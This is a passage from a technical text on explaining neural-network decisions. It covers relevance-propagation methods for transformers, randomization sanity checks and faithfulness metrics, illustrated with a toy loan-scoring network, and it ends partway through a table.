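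Ali and colleagues then looked for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge whether a film review is positive. They explained the difference between its positive and negative scores and ranked the names in the reviews by contribution. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" contributed most to a positive verdict, while "chan" and "castro" were among the names that contributed most to a negative one. The usual test puts different names into a template sentence, which can produce text unlike anything the model has seen. Computing contributions on real reviews avoids that risk, but swapping the names in those reviews would have been a more direct check that the names themselves mattered.

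Treating the attention weights as fixed leaves out why the model attends to one token rather than another. With equal weights, the output in the example would have been 3, so the first token's good match lowered it by 1.6. The contributions of 0.9 and 0.5 do not show this, and the query gets no contribution. In a question about a long document, the word "when" may matter mainly because it directs attention to dates, and conservative propagation misses that part of its influence.

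The method's name also refers to more than one procedure. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied the propagation rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the ordinary layers between them.

### Passing contributions through the weights

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the fixed spread but also sends contributions through the attention weights. It first divides the contribution of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two. Each half is that factor's Shapley value with a baseline of zero, because the product is zero if either factor is. In the example, the values get 0.45 and 0.25, and the weights get the same.

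The next step passes the weights' contributions back through the softmax to the matching scores:

$$C_i = m_i \Big(C'_i - w_i \sum_j C'_j\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is a matching score, $w_i$ is the resulting weight and $C'_i$ is the contribution that reached the weight. The first matching score gets 2.2·(0.45 − 0.9·0.7) = −0.40 and the second gets 0. AttnLRP then divides the −0.40 equally between the query and the first token's key. The negative sign means that the good match lowered the output.

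| Method | Values | Query and keys | Left unassigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.9 and 0.5 | −1.58 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Weights fixed | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| AttnLRP | 0.45 and 0.25 | −0.40 | 1.10 | 1.4 |

The 1.10 goes to a hidden bias in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax gives equal weights even when every matching score is zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. Earlier methods assigned this part to the inputs too. That can give a contribution to a matching score of zero, and the next step back then divides by that zero. For one question about a text on Mount Everest, the contributions under AttnLRP and conservative propagation stayed between −4 and 4, while the older methods produced numbers as large as $10^{15}$.

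AttnLRP's softmax rule has the input-shift problem too, but inside the network. Subtracting 2.2 from both matching scores changes neither the weights nor the output, but it makes the scores 0 and −2.2 and moves the −0.40 from the first token to the second.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on three language models. For LLaMa 2-7b, they used a deletion test, in which they removed tokens in order of contribution and measured the gap between removing the least important first and removing the most important first. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they asked questions about a text and counted how often the token with the largest contribution was in the correct answer. Higher scores are better on both tests.

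| Method | LLaMa, film reviews | LLaMa, next word | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Conservative propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The advantage over conservative propagation is largest on Mixtral, which has additional softmax steps that route each token to specialised parts of the network. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, the two methods are nearly equal. The question-answering test assumes that a model relies only on the words of the answer. Achtibat and colleagues admit this is not quite true, since the model also has to use the question.

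On an image transformer, the rule for the ordinary layers mattered much more than the rule for attention. Conservative propagation scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. The language models did not need the gamma rule because their contributions showed no visible noise.

The memory-saving form of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. An analyst can also run AttnLRP with ordinary gradient code. To explain time-series forecasts, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) multiplies the inputs by a gradient computed with modified rules at the attention and normalisation steps.

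Besides the tokens themselves, a transformer receives a code for each token's position, without which it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing propagation methods, even AttnLRP, ignore this code, which breaks conservation and hides any part of the score that depends on word order.

### Rules for basic operations

Supporting a new kind of model has usually required new code. AttnLRP's own software needs a modified copy of each model it explains. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead has rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and applies each rule wherever its operation occurs.

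The main difficulty is that the record a program keeps for computing gradients lacks some of the numbers that propagation needs. Dividing a contribution between the two terms of a sum requires their values, but PyTorch does not store them because the gradient with respect to each term is 1 regardless of those values. When DynamicLRP reaches such a sum, it creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recalculate the missing ones. It then divides the contribution.

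The paper checked 15 models for text, images and sound, and the rules covered 31,440 of their 31,465 operations. This shows only that the software can run on these models, so the paper also tested whether the explanations were right for four of them. On questions about a text, the token with the largest contribution was inside the correct answer 93.7% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. It was inside the model's own answer 97.5% and 98.6% of the time. This second measure is a better test of an explanation because the model's answer can be wrong.

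DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's result in a deletion test on an image transformer. It ran about 60% faster but used about two thirds more memory. It skipped the softmax in this comparison, so the test does not show whether passing contributions through the attention weights helps.

For sums, the paper proposes dividing a contribution in proportion to the terms' absolute values, an approach Bach and colleagues had avoided. If 3 and −1 add up to 2, this rule assigns them 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 3 and −1. Every transformer layer contains such sums, because it adds each step's output to that step's input. A good score for finding the most important token would not rule out this error, because the score depends only on which contribution is largest.

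### A game played backward from the output

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains how the various backward rules relate to one another by describing the backward pass as a two-player game. The game starts at the output. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or moves to a unit one layer back, and crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.

In the loan network, the routes from the score to missed payments have strengths of 2·1 through $h_1$ and 1·2 through $h_2$. Neither crosses a negative weight, so the first player's total for missed payments is 2 + 2 = 4. The only route to credit history crosses a weight of −1, so its strength of 1 counts toward the opponent's total. Subtracting the opponent's totals from the first player's gives (2, 4, −1), the gradients for the declined applicant.

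In a second version of the game, the players spread their moves over several routes and prefer the stronger ones. The paper proves that this version gives the alpha-beta rule on ReLU networks for every choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered just the positive-only form. As the paper acknowledges, other games on the same network would give other rules, so the proof does not show that the alpha-beta rule is correct.

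The game does suggest new variants. One setting, the temperature, controls how strongly the players favour the best routes. For attention, the paper holds the weights and the spread fixed, as Ali and colleagues do. It tried 2,021 configurations of its own and competing methods on a small set of images, then compared the best of each method on 565 others with an image transformer. With configurations chosen by how much of the contribution fell on the object in the picture, the new method scored 0.711 and AttnLRP 0.644. But AttnLRP did better in a test that removed the most important pixels first, scoring 6.43 against 7.48, where lower is better. Choosing the new method's settings for this second test improved its score to 6.78, which was still worse than AttnLRP's.

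The second result is more important for explaining decisions. If a network recognises horses by a source tag, a good explanation should highlight the tag, but a measure that rewards highlighting the horse will penalise that explanation. The paper tested only image models, so its new variants may not work on text.

### Contributions of internal components

On its way back to the inputs, propagation also gives every hidden unit a contribution, as it did for $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the loan network. In a transformer, the corresponding components are neurons and attention heads (separate copies of the attention step that run side by side). *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to compare the contributions of heads in a translation model, stopping the backward pass at the layer under study.

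Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find neurons that contributed to the predictions of Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given a sentence about where the ice bear lives, the model continues with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 made a notably large contribution, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. For a sentence about what children love to eat, a neuron in layer 18 associated with sweets contributed most. When the researchers switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store."

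This confirms that the neurons affect what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence that the cold neuron was necessary for "Arctic", because the researchers changed both neurons at once, and a strongly amplified neuron may override an answer that many other neurons support.

Activation patching measures a component's effect more directly. The analyst runs the model on two inputs and copies the component's value from one run into the other. Copying the value of $h_1$ from the approved applicant (1, 0, 2) to the declined one changes $h_1$ from 2 to 0, and the score falls from 2 to −2. But this takes one run per component, which is too slow for a model with many thousands of components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying each component's change by its gradient, so it has the same faults as the gradient, such as losing nearly all of the contributions at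 normalisation.

Relevance patching (2025), which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites in its work on components, replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation. This should help wherever the ordinary gradient fails, but the result is still an estimate. An analyst can use it to shortlist components and then patch those directly.

### Genes and pictures as tokens

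Transformers also process other data as tokens. *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that take a list of a cell's active genes as input identify cell types by the genes that biologists use as markers. The study used two collections of about 61,000 cells each, one from blood and one from brain tissue.

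The genes with the largest contributions matched the known markers much better than the most active genes did. When the models had to distinguish 22 subtypes of blood cell, the match was also better for correct predictions than for wrong ones. However, contributions were concentrated at the beginning of the list. Some of the models received the genes in order of activity, so a gene near the beginning could matter because it was informative or only because of its position. It is impossible to tell which from the contributions alone.

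In a further test on pairs of similar subtypes that share two marker genes, the researchers separated the markers' own effect from their interactions with other genes. Their own effect was close to zero. The markers helped to distinguish the subtypes mainly in combination with the rest of the cell, which a single number per token, here a gene, would not show.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also simulated cells with 128 genes, so that they knew which genes regulate which, and trained a model to predict what happens when one gene changes. They found that the contributions changed little with the choice of propagation rule, unlike in the loan example, where the applicant's main reason depended on the rule. The share of the contributions that went to the description of the change was a good indicator of the prediction's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.90, or 0.67 after they controlled for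 simple properties of the predictions.

The contributions were less useful for discovering which genes regulate which. The researchers simulated an analyst who knows the regulators only for the six genes that respond most to each change. The contributions recovered these links better than random choices did, but not significantly better than they recovered links in a randomly rewired network where each gene kept its number of links. They had identified genes that respond strongly rather than genes under direct control, so the comparison with random choices would have been misleading on its own.

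*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses contributions to change a model's answers. Models that take pictures and text sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture, apparently because they rely too much on the text. Before the model writes each token, the method computes the contributions of the picture and the text with AttnLRP. It then adjusts the keys and values in a few small steps so that the picture contributes more, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original predictions. It discards the adjustments after each token.

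With LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, slightly above the best competing method's 87.0%. When the model described pictures, the proportion of sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%. The model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, 72% instead of 75.2%, so some of the improvement may come from saying less. Saying less cannot explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, where the errors fell from 25.6% to 21.2% and the model mentioned slightly more of the objects that were there.

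These results show that the contributions are useful as a control signal, but they could be useful in this way without being accurate. The picture's share of the contributions in LLaVA also rose from 10% to 17%, but the method was designed to raise that share, so the rise is not independent evidence that the model uses the picture more. The more accurate answers are better evidence of this. The method slows the model down because it must repeat the optimisation for every token, and Allouche and Keshet warn that this may rule it out where speed matters.

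### Explaining a long answer

Contributions explain the score of one token at a time, so an answer of 300 tokens has 300 separate explanations. Many of these are uninteresting because they concern words like "the". The analyst has to find the tokens where the answer could have gone differently, and should usually compare the chosen token with a plausible alternative, as with two competing classes. If the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the contributions explain those probabilities but not which token happened to be picked.

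The text the model has already written is also part of its input. In the Everest example, the question was how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. The model had written that the expedition "reached 8," and Achtibat and colleagues explained the next token, 3. Propagation can assign some of the contribution to the 8 before it. That helps explain how the model completed the number, but not why it began with an 8, which needs a separate explanation.

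An analyst who wants one explanation for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can explain the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The contributions to each term then add up in the same way. Raw scores don't work for this because they can all rise together without changing any probability. But the sum still treats the earlier tokens as given at every step. If the first sentence of an answer contains a mistake and the rest follows from it, much of the total may go to that sentence and little to the part of the prompt that caused the mistake.

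The contributions to a language model's words don't show whether those words are true. If a lender asked a language model to write the refusal letter, the contributions to the word "debt" would show only which parts of the prompt made that word likely. Checking whether debt raised the applicant's score would require a separate backward pass through the risk network.

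## Checking that the explanation depends on the trained network

A network's decisions depend on its learned weights, so an explanation of those decisions should depend on them too. But a heatmap can look convincing even if it doesn't depend on the weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed this with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its pictures look strikingly like the heatmaps of some attribution methods. Someone who expects a bird's outline to matter could accept either picture as an explanation.

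### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The randomization test destroys what the network has learned, starting at the output:

1. Compute the contributions on the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and explain the same input again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no learned weights remain.
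4. After each step, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original one.

They also ran a version that randomizes one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained.

In the label-shuffling test, the analyst randomly reassigns the correct answers among the training examples, trains a second network on the result and compares the two networks' explanations. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they got more than 95% of the training examples right, but the networks could only guess on new examples. If the explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

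On the loan network, the randomization test would begin with the output weights. Suppose randomizing them changes the score to $-h_1 + 3h_2$. For the declined applicant (2, 1, 1), the hidden values are still 2 and 1, so the new score is 1.

| Method | Trained network | Random output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (4, 4, −1) | (−2, 5, −3) |
| Positive-only rule | (1.07, 0.93, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
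| DeepLIFT, against the approved (1, 0, 2) | (2, 2.67, 0.33) | (−1, 1, 1) |

All three explanations change, so the methods all pass this step. But the positive-only rule assigns zero to credit history both times, and would do so for any output weights, because credit history only lowers the hidden unit it feeds.

### What failed, and what only looked like a failure

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, a large image classifier, in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Their measures of similarity included the rank correlation between two heatmaps, with and without the signs of the contributions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

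The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero on the way back, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the signs of the contributions were kept. The bird in one picture remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The loan network shows how large this difference can be. If the output weights change from 2 and 1 to −2 and −1, the basic rule's contributions change from (4, 4, −1) to (−4, −4, 1). Ignoring the signs makes the two explanations identical, even though every input that counted towards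 the refusal now counts against it.

Because the input is still a factor in every contribution, even random gradients leave the outline of a digit visible on a black background. This can fool someone looking at a heatmap, but it matters much less to a lender that reports signed numbers.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, removed the leftover picture by comparing each pixel's contributions across classes. Their method computes gradient times input for every class. It keeps a pixel's positive contribution to the chosen class only if it is the largest across all classes, and a negative contribution only if it is the lowest. In a random network with 1,000 classes, a pixel has about one chance in 1,000 of being kept, so the heatmap goes almost blank. Gupta and Arora saw this on VGG-19, another image classifier, whichever layer they randomized.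 The method therefore passes largely because of how it is designed. It also discards contributions, so the rest need not add up to the score.

### How positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the randomization test to many more of the methods that modify the backward pass. They included layer-wise relevance propagation, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Of these modified rules, only DeepLIFT gave explanations that depended properly on the later layers. (The basic rule passed as well, but they count it as a gradient method.)

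They also explained the result for the positive-only rule. Each backward step multiplies the list of contributions by a matrix whose columns show how each unit divides its contribution among the units below. Under this rule, the matrices have no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of them.

Take layers of two units, where each unit passes two thirds of its contribution to one unit below and one third to the other. Leaving out the common factor of 1/3, the matrix and its products are

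$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column shows what arrives below if the whole contribution starts at the left unit, and the right column shows the same for the right unit. The cosine of the angle between the columns measures how similar they are, and a value of 1 means they are proportional. The cosine is 0.80 for one matrix, 0.976 for the product of two and 0.997 for the product of three.

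| Layers passed | Shares if all starts at the left unit | Shares if all starts at the right unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% and 33% | 33% and 67% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 56% and 44% | 44% and 56% | 0.976 |
| 3 | 52% and 48% | 48% and 52% | 0.997 |

After ten layers the ratio is 29,525 to 29,524, or the reverse. Even if the output layer gave all the credit to one unit, the credit at the input barely depends on which unit it was.

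Sixt and colleagues prove that the columns of a product of non-negative matrices converge to a single direction if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Each further layer only mixes the existing columns in non-negative amounts, so the possible results lie in a cone that keeps narrowing. Once the cone has narrowed to a line, later layers can change only the heatmap's overall strength, and scaling the heatmap for display removes that difference.

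Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

are at right angles, and they stay at right angles however often one multiplies the matrix by itself. But negative entries are no guarantee. If both of the 1s in $A$ become −1, the columns of the triple product have a cosine of −0.997. They point in almost exactly opposite directions, so a change at the top can do little more than flip the sign of every contribution.

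### Which rules the fault affects

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to measure the loss on a six-layer network, VGG-16 and the deeper classifier ResNet-50. They replaced the contributions at a late layer with random numbers, propagated these back, and repeated the process with different random numbers. With most of the modified rules, the cosine similarity between the results was at least 0.99. With the positive-only rule, it was typically above 0.999999, even on the six-layer network.

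| Method | Effect of the later layers on the explanation |
|---|---|
| Positive-only rule, excitation backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition | Almost none |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Almost none |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | More on VGG-16, still little on ResNet-50; noisy heatmaps |
| Basic rule near the output, alpha-beta below | Changes the strength of whole regions on VGG-16 but not the details within them |
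| Basic rule, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Preserved |
| Occlusion and sampled Shapley values | Preserved, since they need no backward pass |

The theorem does not cover the gamma rule, which keeps some negative terms, but the gamma rule approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The 2013 algorithm also has non-negative shares below its classifier, but it is probably less affected because its network was shallow and its maximum nodes do not mix contributions.

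DeepLIFT avoids the loss seen in the other methods because, in its full form, positive and negative contributions can turn into each other as they are traced back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT showed the same loss. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they predicted the result from the theory and changed only one part of the method.

As a result, a heatmap may not show why the network chose one class over another. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked this because most benchmark pictures contain only one kind of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object looks right for any class.

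It also weakens one part of the horse study. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained their neural network with α = 2 and β = 1, so its heatmaps might have highlighted the horse and rider even if the later layers relied on something else. Their experiment with the source tag avoids this weakness because it did not rely on heatmaps.

For the loan network the loss is not a concern. It has a single hidden layer, so there is no long product of matrices.

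### Guided backpropagation and the recovered picture

Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) used it and the plain gradient to explain VGG-16's scores for different classes on a picture of a tabby cat. The plain gradient changed a great deal from class to class, while guided backpropagation produced almost the same clean image each time.

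Their analysis starts with a random network that has one convolutional layer. For a patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation adds up

$$\sum_i \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

Here $w_i$ is a filter, $v_i$ is the weight that links its output to the class score, and the last factor is 1 if the filter is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. Each active filter points within 90 degrees of the patch's direction. In a large random collection, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the sum points in the direction of the patch and the heatmap reproduces the image. Choosing another class changes the $v_i$ and so selects different filters, but another large random selection has nearly the same sum. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative values of $v_i$. Filters then have negative weights as often as positive ones, so the components along the patch also cancel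 and the result is noise.

Nie and colleagues estimate that filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand copies to recover the image with an error below 0.1. They extend the result to deeper random networks, and to deconvolution when the network also has maximum nodes.

The theorem does not apply directly to trained filters, because they are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters cover only some directions, and that patches matching none of them disappear from the heatmap. This would explain why guided backpropagation removes parts of the background and seems to pick out what matters. However, the selection would come from the early filters and not from the choice of class.

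Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided heatmaps identical when early layers were random. The main finding still held after the correction. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer in their own runs, the heatmaps stayed the same.

### Whether the test picture decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained and an untrained network can produce similar heatmaps because of the task. If an image contains only a single digit, the trained network should rely on the digit, and the untrained one may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the image. We can then learn little about the attribution method from the similarity.

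They therefore built tasks where a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit network and the shape for the shape network, and both heatmaps differed from those of a random network. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The heatmaps covered both photographs before training and concentrated on the espresso afterward.

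These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. They do not contradict Sixt and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could differ in every layer, and a method that loses information from the later layers can still reflect changes in the early ones. The evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps judged by eye.

Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that a failed test applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method's explanations are independent of the network's weights in every case.

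### How much random weights really change

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the procedure itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments do not depend on that interest.

Their simplest argument is that noise does well on the test, where lower similarity is better. An attribution method that returned new random numbers every time would produce uncorrelated heatmaps, which get nearly the lowest similarity possible. Gradients in deep networks do well partly because they are noisy.

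Randomizing a network from the top leaves its lower layers unchanged, and an input that those layers do not respond to cannot affect the output. A faithful explanation should therefore stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, the heatmaps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and still marked grass and the surface of a lake as unimportant.

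Large values also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose the values in one group of units are at least ten times those in another group of the same size, and random weights give the group with larger values a positive total. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the other group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much.

Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which copy a layer's values past the next few layers. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The explanation hardly changed either, which was correct because the network's behaviour had hardly changed.

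Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomization has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

This is a strong case against ranking, but it does not justify the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues compared cat and dog heatmaps from a fully trained network, with no random weights. The heatmaps were almost the same even though the two scores were different.

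### Revised tests and current practice

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. One version randomizes the network from the bottom up and averages the heatmaps over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them, which removes much of the noise. As expected, gradient methods did worse than before, and guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule scored about the same. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so by this measure noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

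The other version does not compare heatmaps with each other. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat{e}$ is the one from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the contributions, which is high when their values are spread evenly over a wide range. Pure noise no longer scores best, because its entropy is equally high for both networks. But the measure ignores which input has which contribution. If the applicant's contributions changed from (4, 4, −1) to (−1, 4, 4), $q$ would be zero, even though debt and credit history had swapped contributions.

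Researchers still use the original test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it with several variants and considers it applicable to any type of explanation whose similarity can be measured. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied it to a method that uses a model only by feeding it masked inputs. Shuffling one layer at a time gave correlations of about 0.1 for three of the five layers reported, but 0.92 for another. Since the method never reads the weights, the 0.92 probably means that shuffling that layer had little effect on the model's outputs.

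In 2026, *Hidden Monotonicity* used the test only as a supplementary check and cited its known shortcomings. The paper randomized the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16. Its version of layer-wise relevance propagation works on a network rewritten without negative weights. The heatmaps from this version changed little, as one would expect from Sixt and colleagues' theorem, while those from the paper's gradient-based versions changed much more.

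*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes by which contributions travel back instead of the resulting heatmaps. This distinguishes trained networks from random ones even where their heatmaps look alike. The comparison can show that the weights influenced the backward calculation, but that is little help to someone who sees only the heatmap.

Since 2024, researchers have still required explanations to depend on the network's weights, but the more careful ones no longer treat a similarity score as a measure of an explanation's quality.

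### What a pass or a failure means

If a method passes, the user may conclude that its contributions respond to the learned weights, but those contributions can still be wrong. Random noise passes, and so does the positive-only rule on the loan network, even though that rule hides the benefit of a good credit history. A method also isn't better than another just because its heatmaps changed more.

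If a method fails, the user should first check that the random weights changed the score, that the comparison kept the signs, and that skip connections or unchanged lower layers do not account for the similarity. If it still fails, the user should not rely on the method to find faults in that network or to explain why it chose one class over another. The heatmap may still show what the early layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues suggest this can be enough for some tasks, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features are informative and there is little conflicting evidence.

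When the network has several classes, another useful check is to compare the explanations of two different class scores from the trained network, which avoids any effect of random weights. If the explanations are the same although the scores depend on different inputs, the method fails to distinguish between the scores.

The loan network has only one score, so the lender should replace all its weights many times and compare the signed contributions. The formula for the basic rule guarantees that the contributions depend on the weights, so the test is mainly useful for catching programming errors, such as running the explanation on an old copy of the network instead of the one used to refuse the applicant.

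## Testing whether the inputs with large contributions matter to the output

To show that contributions are right, an analyst has to test their faithfulness, because a randomization test cannot show this. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the model behaves on the input being explained. Analysts usually test it by changing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and seeing how the score changes.

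### Replacing one input at a time

The simplest such test is occlusion, here replacing each input with its value in a reference case instead of with zero. With the approved applicant (1, 0, 2) as the reference, the declined applicant (2, 1, 1) gives these results:

| Input replaced | New case | New score | Fall in score | Contribution (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
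| Missed payments | (2, 0, 1) | −1 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Credit history | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The falls in score rank the inputs in the same order as the contributions. But the falls add up to 6, while the contributions add up to 5, the actual difference between the two applicants' scores. The extra point comes from $h_2$, which is 1 for the declined applicant. Replacing either the missed payments or the credit history switches this unit off, so both falls include that point. Replacing the two inputs together lowers the score by only 3, although their separate falls add up to 4. The Rescale rule divides the point between them, giving two thirds to missed payments and one third to credit history.

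Missed payments alone lower the score by 3, credit history alone lowers it by 1, and the two together lower it by 3. No pair of numbers can match all three results, so the mismatch is not a sign of a mistake.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces the inputs one after another, largest contribution first, without putting any of them back. If the explanation is good, the score falls quickly. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ inputs with the largest contributions and $x^{\setminus S_k}$ the case with those inputs replaced. The average fall over $L$ steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve, is

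$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[ s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k}) \right]$$

For the declined applicant, replacing the missed payments lowers the score from 2 to −1, replacing the debt as well lowers it to −3, and then replacing the credit history has no effect. Starting with 0 before any replacement, the total falls are 0, 3, 5 and 5, which average 3.25. Such an average is hard to interpret alone, so *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) suggests comparing it with the results of a random order and of the best order that a search can find. Here the six possible orders average 2.67, and none averages more than 3.25.

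The test uses only the order of the contributions. It would give the same result if missed payments had a contribution of 100.

The insertion test instead starts from the reference case and restores the applicant's real values, largest contribution first, so a good explanation makes the score rise early. The loan scores are −3, −1, 1 and 2, and they would be the same if the debt were restored before the missed payments. Unlike the deletion test, the insertion test therefore can't show which of the two matters more to this applicant.

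### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Jay DeYoung and colleagues designed two related measures for explanations that pick out a group of words $R$ as the reason for a decision:

$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when we remove the group of inputs, and it should be high. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when we keep only the group, and it should be low. The original measures use the probability of the predicted class, but the loan example uses the score. If the lender names only missed payments, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 3. If it names only debt, comprehensiveness drops to 2 but sufficiency is still 3.

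Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests the sizes of the contributions as well as their order:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[ \left( \phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)] \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $I$ is a change subtracted from the input, and $\phi$ is the explanation, which gives each input's contribution per unit of that input. The first term is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual drop. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared error over the changes the analyst chooses to test, so a lower value means the explanation predicts these drops better.

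That decision can determine the result. The table compares four explanations of the 5-point difference when each input is replaced separately and when all three are replaced at once.

| Explanation | Contributions | Infidelity, one at a time | Infidelity, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate falls | (2, 3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
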